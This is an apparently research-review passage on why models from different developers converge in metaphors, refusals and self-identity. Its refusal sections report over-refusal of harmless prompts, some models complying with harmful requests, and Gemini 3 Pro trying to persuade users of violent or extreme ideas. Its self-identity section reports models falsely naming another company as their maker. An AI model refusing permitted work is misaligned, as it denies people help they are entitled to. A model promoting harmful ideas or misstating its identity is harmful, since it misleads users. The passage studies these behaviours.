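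| Subject | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Base models from three developers thus agreed on images for doubt and language before any post-training, and produced different but related images for hope. Similar post-training can't explain this agreement, although it may be why the finished assistants give such answers without special prompting.

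Metaphors for time are a counterexample, because nearly all finished assistants compare time to a river, but only one of the three base models preferred that metaphor. The OLMo 3 base model preferred a thief, while its sample answers after SFT describe time as a river. Post-training appears to have moved OLMo towards the answer that other model families give, although the two tests also used different prompts. Llama's preferred metaphor for language changed too, from a bridge in the base model to a map after the format training.

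A base model's most common answer also depends on the examples in its prompt. With one set of familiar metaphors as examples, 82% of answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional examples, only 27% used the river, and 71% were spread over 26 images other than the river and the thief. A base model therefore seems to have several possible defaults, and both prompting and SFT can determine which one appears.

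An independent study supports the idea that an assistant-like opening narrows what follows. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

Here H is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of an answer N tokens long. If four next tokens were equally likely at every step, the branching factor would be 4. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Giving a base model a first word such as "Sure" also reduced it. The opening of a reply may therefore cause much of this reduction, which would matter most for one-word answers because the opening is the whole answer.

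### Random numbers

Asking a model for random numbers lets researchers compare its whole range of answers before and after SFT. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave 15 tasks, such as choosing a digit or rolling a die, to checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They started the answers with 100 different openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

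In the base models, the number depended on the opening, so one opening might lead mostly to 7 and another to 1. After SFT, the openings gave almost the same distribution of numbers, which was close to one that a particular opening had already produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the probability on the most likely numbers in that distribution. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed.

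They also found that a seed from one model family could match the answers of a model from another. For a given task, they searched the OLMo 2 base model for the opening whose answers best matched those of Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. As Tülu 3 went through its training stages, its answers collapsed onto the distribution that this opening produced in OLMo 2, even though Tülu 3 was built on Meta's Llama 3.1. This suggests that different base models contain some of the same candidate answers.

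Samanta and colleagues describe the two training pipelines as completely independent, but the Allen Institute also used its Tülu 3 recipe for OLMo 2, so similar post-training could have selected the same numbers in both. A match is also weaker evidence when it is the closest one found in a search of 100 openings. For naming a colour or giving a one-word metaphor for time, 100 openings weren't enough to find the seed, so the evidence for this account is weakest for the kind of answer that the census and the metaphor tests measure.

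### Why some studies blame preference tuning

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, instead attributes the loss of variety to DPO. Liu asked models factual questions ten times each and counted the questions on which all ten answers fell into one group. For Zephyr, an assistant built on a Mistral base model, the share of these questions rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

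This count is strict, since a model could lose much of its variety at SFT and still give one different answer in ten. But Liu also measured average uncertainty per token, which has no such threshold, and it too fell more at DPO than at SFT. The counting method alone therefore doesn't explain the contrast with OLMo. The training recipe also matters, because Tülu 3 gave ten matching answers to only 0.5% of questions even after DPO and reinforcement learning.

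*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares post-training recipes applied to one base model, OLMo 3 7B. The Allen Institute trained that model into a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The institute also made several RL-Zero versions, which skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each version 15 kinds of task and measured how much its answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

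| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lost similar amounts of variety in total, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, and DPO removed more. The comparison is imperfect because the Allen Institute started Instruct's SFT from a Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's smaller loss at the SFT stage therefore includes a partial recovery of the variety that Think's SFT had removed.

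These results largely reconcile the studies. SFT can bring out answers that the base model already favours, and preference tuning can narrow them further if some variety remains after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues, like Liu, measured variety within one model, while Parikh tested agreement between models and found that SFT had the largest effect. For longer answers, the later stages also increase agreement, as Qiu and colleagues found with Tülu 3 and OLMo 3.

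Karouzos and colleagues report that, besides the two models used to train Think, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 supplied examples for Instruct. OLMo 3 therefore moves furthest towards the common answers during SFT, when it is learning to imitate other developers' models. This timing doesn't show whether similar training methods or distillation caused the likeness. RL-Zero's 93% suggests, though, that reinforcement learning alone, without those examples, does little to narrow a model's answers.

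### Old clichés and recent habits

The base models in the metaphor tests were all trained on text collected after chatbot prose had reached the web. Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 all produced the metaphor of doubt as a shadow, which could come from an old human cliché or a recent chatbot habit. The tests can't be used to distinguish the two. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give uniform answers, and suggest that its pretraining may have included more assistant-like text. They did not examine the corpora closely, though a preliminary check found that an image's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict which images the models used most.

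Models trained only on old text could help show where in training the shared answers appear. The closest existing test is of writing style. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write as people did between 1831 and 1930, and trained a classifier to distinguish real passages from machine-written ones. All the models' writing kept at least some of a style that language models share. One of the models was Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and, according to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), was trained only on text from before 1931.

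Talkie can't have learned this style from chatbot prose in its pretraining text, unless some leaked in by mistake. But its makers used modern AI feedback to turn it into a conversational model. They say, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison, that this feedback inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic, and that a smaller version came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles". This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a model can pick up a typical chatbot habit from post-training alone. The classifier may also have reacted to something common to all machine-written text, such as predictable wording, rather than to chatbot style in particular.

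Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, kept modern influence out of post-training more strictly. They pretrained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913. For its SFT, they allowed only answers made from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, but not the answers. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's knowledge and whether later facts had leaked in, but not which metaphors or words it tends to use.

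Nobody appears to have run the metaphor test or the census on base models trained on text from before chatbots. Pythia and the first LLaMA would qualify, as would Llama 2, whose pretraining text ends in September 2022. Yang and colleagues included Llama 2, but they measured how much post-training narrows its answers, not whether those answers match the ones other model families give.

The most informative comparison would use models that differ only in the date of their training text. Luo and colleagues mention several series of models with a new cut-off for each year from 2000 to 2024. A researcher could give the 2021 and 2024 models from one series the same metaphor prompts and one-word questions, and then fine-tune both on the same human-written answers. If both models gave the shadow and the oak, those answers would come from human text. If only the 2024 model did, exposure to AI text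 would be the likely cause, particularly if its most common answers were closer to ChatGPT's than to those of people writing in the same years.

The two models would need the same filtering and the same mix of sources, since a change in either could also change their favourite answers. TypewriterLM would be a poorer test because people in 1913 may have had different clichés, and an opening like "Sure! Happy to help" would be rare in its training text. A small model trained on text up to 2021 might also fail to give "serendipity" because of its size rather than the date of its text. The largest models in the yearly series have 4 billion parameters, and even the larger OLMo 3 7B never picked the word at any stage.

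## Refusals before and after chatbot text reached the web

Refusals are a good place to look for the influence of AI text on the web. People seldom write "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", so a base model that produces such a sentence may well have learned it from a chatbot. Models can be alike in how often they refuse, which requests they refuse and how they word the refusal. These have to be measured separately, because two models could each refuse a tenth of all requests without refusing any of the same ones, or refuse the same tenth in different words.

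### Base models that refuse

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding that base models refuse some harmful instructions. This contradicts the common assumption among researchers that a model learns to refuse only in post-training.

In the 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them. The base models were a very small Qwen 1.5, Google's Gemma 2 9B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

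LLaMA 1 matters most here because its web text ends before November 2022. It too refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without training on chatbot text. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would, but LLaMA 1 tended to give short, blunt statements, and sometimes claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, gave long, moralising explanations. Judging by the models' internal activity, chat training seemed to strengthen a mechanism that Qwen and Gemma already had, but to change LLaMA 1 more deeply.

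These models may have learned to refuse from human text, with the later ones picking up how to phrase their refusals from chatbot text. The researchers considered this possibility but did not claim to have shown it. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

Readers of the experiment questioned whether Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were base models in the usual sense. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the next generation, the company added instruction data to pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, along with text written by Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce unsafe text, which probably removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. Either choice could produce chat-like refusals even without chatbot answers on web pages.

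Another difficulty is that when a prompt presents a conversation with an assistant, a refusal may be the most likely next line. One of the researchers tested this on Pythia 12B, an open model trained on text from before ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when it also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. Many of the refusals under the fuller prompt were statements of inability or confusion. The researchers' best guess was that people write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online often enough for a model to learn it from them.

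The scoring method may also exaggerate the difference between old and new models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how often a base model refused harmless requests. Matching stock refusal phrases gave 0.4%, while a classifier that judged the answer's content gave 3.2%, probably because base models don't reliably use the stock phrases. Matching phrases taken from chatbots will count more refusals in a model that has learned to write like a chatbot, even if an older model refuses just as often in other words.

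More recent measurements show no clear rise in refusals as the training text gets newer. The last three rows of the table come from *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), which put 200 harmful requests directly to each model. Ministral is a small model from Mistral.

| Base model | Pretraining text from after ChatGPT? | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, plain prompt | No | 13% |
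| LLaMA 1 7B | No | About half |
| Ministral | Yes | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 47.5% |
| Qwen | Yes | 97.5% |

Meta's models from before and after ChatGPT refused about equally often. The requests and prompts differed, which could hide a moderate change, but there is no sign of a large one. *SafeEvo* (2026), using another set of harmful requests, found refusal rates of 15% to 48% in base models.

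The web alone does not easily explain the spread in refusal rates among the recent models. Their developers collect much of the same public text, yet Qwen refused more than three times as often as Ministral. Alibaba probably put something into pretraining that Mistral did not. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests filtered data or examples written to teach safety.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes how a developer can write refusal examples. Its researchers took pages from FineWeb that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful and had a language model turn each one into a dialogue in which a user makes a request related to the page and an assistant declines, briefly explaining why. They then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that a model would not learn to refuse only in that format. A base model trained on these dialogues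 could refuse in fluent chatbot prose even if its developer had removed every chatbot answer from the crawl. Its phrasing might still come from another model, since a model wrote the dialogues.

In the open OLMo models, refusal comes mostly from post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) put 60 harmful requests to successive OLMo checkpoints. The base model refused few of them, and every checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning onwards refused nearly all. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in OLMo 3 7B after pretraining with the pattern in the finished model. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.155, about twice what chance would give. Although OLMo 3's pretraining text is recent, it seems to have produced only a weak early form of the refusal pattern.

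Pretraining one model on a crawl that includes chatbots' refusals, and another on the same crawl without them, could settle how much chatbot text contributes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that this kind of experiment is affordable at a modest size. Its researchers pretrained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI systems. Models trained only on historical text would be a cruder comparison. One that Luo and colleagues list, GPT-1900, was trained on text that ends in 1900, in which an assistant would be a person in a shop or an office.

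### How often assistants refuse, and what

Finished assistants from different developers refuse everyday requests about equally often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, the source of the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts. Beam, an open-weight model, and Qwen 3.8 Max each refused 2.3%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3%. The similar rates mean little, because nearly all of these requests are harmless and any useful assistant would answer them.

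We learn more from requests that look dangerous but aren't. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of about 1,100 such prompts, which human annotators judged safe to answer in a suitable context. The table gives refusal rates on this test and on OR-Bench, an older and easier one.

| Model | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5% | 58.1% |
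| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.7% | 22.8% |
| Command R+ | 1.5% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 18.3% |

The strictest model refused more than four times as many FalseReject prompts as the most permissive one. On both tests, both Claude models ranked above all three Llama models, which ranked above the rest. On a third test, XSTest, the Claude and Llama models overlapped.

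Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models refuse the same prompts. For seven models, they calculated what share of the prompts one model refused were also ones that another refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused.

These figures sound high, but a strict model will refuse much of what any other model refuses, whatever its reasons. Take Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 84% of all the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which refused 23%. If their refusals were completely unrelated, Haiku would still refuse 84% of the prompts that Qwen refused, while Qwen would refuse only 23% of those that Haiku refused. An overlap therefore has to be divided by the model's overall refusal rate:

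excess overlap = share of B's refused prompts that A also refuses / share of all prompts that A refuses

An excess overlap of 1 means that the two models' refusals are unrelated. Claude refused 67% of the FalseReject prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and these made up 77% of all Claude's refusals. GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half of the prompts. If it refused 55% of them, and the two models' refusals were unrelated, about 55% of Claude's refusals would be on prompts that GPT-4.5 also refused. The actual share was 77%, so the excess overlap would be 77/55, or 1.4. If GPT-4.5 had refused 70% of the prompts, the excess overlap would be only 1.1.

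If the overlap figures count refusals the same way as the overall rates, the excess can't be higher than about 1.5, because GPT-4.5 refused at least half of the prompts. The two models seem to agree more than unrelated models would, but by much less than a reader might infer from the 67% and 77% figures.

The same problem affects Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, whose overlaps exceed 80%. Zhang and colleagues think these models mostly refuse a subset of the prompts that other models also refuse. They may be right, but models that refuse few prompts will have high overlaps with stricter ones in any case.

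Even if models share more refusals than expected, one need not have learned from another. Zhang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite each prompt to look more dangerous while staying harmless. They kept a rewritten prompt only if at least one of four models (two Llamas, Command R+ and Mistral 7B) refused it. Some prompts will have ended up looking much more dangerous than others, and cautious models would be more likely to refuse those even if their developers had never seen each other's work. The annotators thought all the prompts were answerable, so the shared refusals are mistakes. That makes them better evidence of a common influence than shared correct refusals would be, though the influence could be similar safety training.

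Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found more difference between model families than the overlap figures suggest. They tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts and used other language models to judge the answers. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. Llama 3 8B, which refused 11.1%, declined to help plan a website for debates about freedom of speech.

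Models that refused more harmless prompts were no more likely to refuse harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. Llama 3 8B complied with 0.3% of harmful prompts, while DeepSeek-R1-7B, which refused almost no harmless prompts, complied with 29.7%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused more harmless prompts than any other model but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Models with the same overall refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in which prompts they refuse.

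Within families, the rates were steadier. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%, while the Qwen models' rates stayed low across generations. Al Hasan and Biswas tested whether the gap between the two families was large compared with the variation within each. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time for refusals of harmless prompts (p = 0.07) and 14% of the time for compliance with harmful prompts. Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold, but with so few generations per family, only a very large gap could have. The pattern is plausible, especially since the FalseReject figures show a similar one, but these tests alone don't establish it.

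Models from different developers also differ on clearly harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that one version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of a set of such requests.

In at least one area, Google's models have moved further from their rivals in what they refuse, even as AI text online grew quickly. If that text were making models refuse the same things, these differences should be shrinking. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade someone of plainly harmful ideas, such as support for violence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Gemini 3 Pro tried for almost every request, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

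*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from four families and found no common direction in refusals either. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, Mistral's Pixtral models slightly less, and Qwen's slightly more. Claude refused most often in both rounds. Each developer seems to have adjusted its models for its own reasons, though two releases per family are too few to show a long trend.

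### How models word a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 16 models' answers to 200 harmful requests, counting a model with reasoning switched on as separate from the same model without it. About 77% of the answers were refusals. GPT-5.5 then classified each refusal by the reason given, if any, and by features such as apologies. On 100 answers that people had also classified, its labels matched theirs 95% of the time on whether the model had refused and 94% on the reason.

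The older models in the study mostly refused with a fixed sentence. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request", and the 70B version "I can't assist with that request". Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) found in *From Threat to Tool* that small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also worded their refusals differently from each other, and that Mistral's usually came later in the answer.

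GPT-4o's and Llama's sentences are both recognisable as chatbot refusals, but their stock phrases differ. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals, while neither of the Llama 3.1 models that Li and colleagues tested apologised in any. Llama 3.1 learned from text that runs into 2023, when ChatGPT's apologies were already online, so Meta's post-training evidently replaced whatever the base model had learned from them.

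Qwen3-32B was closer to GPT-4o because it apologised in most of its refusals. It could have learned to do this from web pages or through distillation from OpenAI's models. But many people also apologise when they turn someone down.

Newer refusals are more varied, and most give a reason. The table shows how often a refusal contained an apology, gave no reason, or explained that the request was harmful, illegal or wrong. The remaining refusals cited the company's rules or the model's limits.

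| Model | Apology | No reason | Ethical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 92% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 23% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 1% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 10% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 18% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 77% | 21% |

In this respect the models from different developers have become more alike. OpenAI's wording changed most, and it ended up close to that of Claude, whose refusals already included a judgement of the request in 2024. If exposure through the web were the cause, other families should instead have drifted towards GPT-4o's short apology, because OpenAI's models have probably written more of the AI text online than any other developer's.

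Apologies are an even clearer case. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%. The old apologies were still on the web, so a model that copied its refusals from there would have kept apologising. Both companies must have trained the apologies away, deliberately or as a side effect of something else.

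Similar post-training could also explain what the newer refusals have in common. Across all 16 models, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% went on to provide safer information. Li and colleagues connect this with "safe completion", a training approach that rewards a model for giving whatever safe help it can instead of only declining. Developers can adopt it from published research without training on each other's output.

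Refusals still differ considerably between models, even within a generation. Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 14%, although Alibaba released them together and probably pretrained them on much the same text. The Qwen3 models also left the refusal implicit in 22–34% of cases, for example by saying that they did not condone something. Most other models rarely did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or its nature as an AI in 68% of refusals, and no other model did so in more than 10%. On the FalseReject prompts, Microsoft's Phi-4 models often gave a cautious partial answer where GPT-4o would either refuse or comply in full.

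These are all finished assistants, and post-training may have hidden anything they learned from the web. The chat-like refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 remain the best evidence that chatbot text affects wording, but that evidence comes from an informal reading of the answers. A firmer test would count exact sentences, such as GPT-4o's apology and Llama's "I can't fulfill that request", in the output of base models trained on text from different years. If the web is the source, GPT-4o's sentence should be more common in base models trained on more recent text, whoever developed them, even if the developer's assistants never apologise.

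## What models say about their maker and their nature

Self-presentation is a less clear sign of one model's influence on another than it first appears, because a wrong name can arise in several ways and developers can change what a model says about itself with very little training. It appears unusually clear because when a rival's model says "I am ChatGPT", the name must come from something that ChatGPT wrote or that people wrote about it. By contrast, a base model can learn to refuse requests from human text older than chatbots.

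### Models that give another model's name

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3. Soon after its release in December 2024, users asked it what model it was and got the answer "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. When Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, generated eight answers, five named ChatGPT and three named DeepSeek-V3. In TechCrunch's own tests, reported in an article that also appears as EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, the model answered questions about DeepSeek's programming interface with instructions for OpenAI's.

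*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists several similar mistakes by earlier models. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to an OpenAI link. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed training data that many companies use. ByteDance's Seed called itself ChatGPT. When users wrote in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro gave its name as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

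GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. OpenAI collected most of GPT-4's training text before the model was public, so that text would mention only its predecessors. Every developer has this problem because a new model's name hardly appears in its own pretraining text, while the names of established chatbots appear often.

Newer models still make these mistakes. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a 2026 survey of 102 models, 36 of which gave another model's name at least once. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

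How often models correctly name themselves varies widely by language. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an undated page of test results, gives each model's share of correct answers in ten languages. The table shows the best and worst language for some of the models.

| Model | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| hy3-preview | Chinese, 98% | French, 1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | Chinese, 97% | French, 10% |
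| GLM-5.1 | Chinese, 95% | Korean, 26% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Spanish, 98% | Korean, 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | German, 100% | Chinese, 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | Korean, 100% | English, 66% |

A model can fail this test without naming a rival, because it may give no name at all. Several Chinese models did best in Chinese, which suggests that their developers taught them their names mainly with Chinese examples. GPT-5.5 did worst in English, which doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst in French, at 84%, so it must have named itself correctly at least that often in Chinese, and its claims to be ChatGPT or DeepSeek were exceptions.

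### Whether a wrong name means a copied model

Some users took these answers as evidence that one company was selling another's model. The full headline of TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* calls the answer "all the proof I need". Li and colleagues tested the suspicion more carefully by asking 27 models questions such as "Who are you?" Seven of them misidentified themselves or their origins.

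The researchers then compared the models' outputs in general. Versions of one model usually produced similar distributions of outputs, while separately built models produced different ones. The outputs of the models that gave wrong names diverged clearly, so Li and colleagues concluded that these were distinct models and attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements.

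The comparison is good evidence against simple relabelling but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn some habits from a teacher's answers without reproducing the teacher's whole range of outputs. It also can't rule out exposure through the web. Calling the error a hallucination doesn't explain why a model would give the name ChatGPT rather than another.

The result does show that a wrong name is a poor guide to how a model behaves. DeepSeek-V3 has called itself ChatGPT, but in the *Artificial Hivemind* study its answers were no closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o than to those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Conversely, Writer's Palmyra X5 has its own name, but its one-word answers were almost indistinguishable from a Qwen model's in Bruckner's test.

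### Pressing models to name their maker

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested how easily indirect questions bring out a wrong name. They wrote 12 prompts, three with images. In one, the model has to complete a sign that names its developer, for a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now. In another, it has to say which organisation a detective in a low-budget film would accuse of having made it.

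A Gemini model put the prompts to 16 models, ten times each, leaving out the images for models that accept only text. If an answer was evasive, it asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A larger Gemini model then sorted the conversations into four groups: correct maker, direct false claim, false claim in a hedge or a piece of role-play, and no clear answer. The researchers calculated two rates:

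strict rate = direct false claims / all conversations

lenient rate = (direct false claims + hedged or role-played false claims) / all conversations

MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rates, at 82% strict and 96% lenient. Qwen3.5-Plus had 74% and 92%, and Step-3.5-Flash had 66% and 81%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were close to zero. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

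Krishna and Jain see this as a possible sign of distillation, but describe their evidence as correlational. The main difficulty is the lack of a baseline. A model that only weakly associates itself with its real maker will probably name a famous company if a user keeps pressing it for one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be likely answers even if the model had learned about them only from news articles. False names would point to distillation only if they matched a particular teacher more often than that company's fame would predict.

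The prompts also encourage invention, so a model that names a company in a detective story may just be writing fiction. The strict rate is meant to exclude such answers, but the researchers checked some of the judgements by hand and found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

The rates can fall quickly between releases. Kimi's strict rate dropped from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen's from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened their identity training, though they could not confirm it. Such training can use very little data, as with OLMo 2's 240 fixed question-and-answer pairs. A model giving its correct name is therefore weak evidence that its developer did not use distillation. A developer could also delete the teacher model's name from the examples before training on them.

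### How to tell the causes apart

A model can learn a wrong name from web text, because a base model completes a phrase such as "I am an AI assistant called" with names that often appear in similar sentences in its training data. It can also learn one through distillation, when the developer trains it on a teacher model's answers without removing those that give the teacher's name.

The system prompt also affects whether users see the wrong name. It is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it can tell the model its name. People who use the model through a programming interface may send no system prompt, or one that gives no name, such as the "You are a helpful assistant" that came with most of the STEMMA prompts. The model then relies on what it learned in training. A missing system prompt can explain why a mistake becomes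 visible, but not why the model names a particular rival.

| Possible cause | Name to expect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | A well-known chatbot, perhaps a different one in each language | The base model already gives the name, and newer base models give it more often |
| Distillation | The teacher | The name first appears after post-training, and the training examples contain it |
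| Missing system prompt | Whatever name training left as the default | Adding the right name to the system prompt corrects the answer |
| Relabelled model | The real maker | The two models' outputs match on unrelated questions too |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that web pages used in pretraining contained OpenAI answers, which supports the web as the reason V3 gives ChatGPT's name. But the statement covers only pretraining, so it doesn't rule out ChatGPT answers among the examples used for V3's supervised fine-tuning. The assistant's answers can't settle this, but DeepSeek also published the base model, so outsiders could check whether it already gave ChatGPT's name before fine-tuning.

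Distillation is a more natural explanation than web text for Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude. OpenAI's models have probably written more of the AI text online, so a model that learned its name from the web alone would more likely call itself ChatGPT. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is also one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The wrong name is consistent with the accusation, but neither shows how Kimi learned the name. Qwen3.5-Plus and Step-3.5-Flash also had high rates of false claims, though their developers were not among the three accused.

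Web text seems a better explanation than distillation for Gemini calling itself Wenxin and Claude calling itself DeepSeek. Google and Anthropic had little obvious reason to distil those models, and the wrong names came up in Chinese, where web text is likely to mention local chatbots often. But contractors could have used a local chatbot to write Chinese training examples. Web text probably causes some wrong names and distillation causes others, and nobody has measured how many come from each.

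### Denials of feelings and consciousness

Models also make similar statements about their nature. Many answer questions about their inner life with some version of "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cites DeTure's study of 115 models from more than 25 providers, which found that denying inner experience was a stable trained behaviour across the group. Whether such statements are true is a separate question from why rival models make them.

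Šekrst expected to find that models had picked up the denial from web text, so she compared two open model families. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a corpus from before transcripts of chatbot conversations were common. OLMo 2 came later, and Šekrst describes its corpus as including such transcripts. She ran a fixed set of 40 test items on saved copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from many points in pretraining. She then tested OLMo after each stage of post-training. In all, she collected about 90,000 continuations.

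On the most direct test, the OLMo base model was no more likely than Pythia to produce the denial. It should have been more likely if web text had taught the denial. Šekrst gave both models the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of pretraining, "feelings" had 0.5% of the six words' combined probability in Pythia and 0.1% in OLMo. Both models put more than 90% on "access", since people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings". OLMo's probability for "feelings" stayed low throughout its four trillion tokens of pretraining.

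The base models differed more in how often they wrote as an AI. Pythia produced a first-person statement of being an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidental. OLMo did so in 765 of 40,000, or about 1.9%, but 74% of those came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot, where OLMo was writing a character's lines. When the prompt was just a question, the rate was 0.8%.

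### What post-training added

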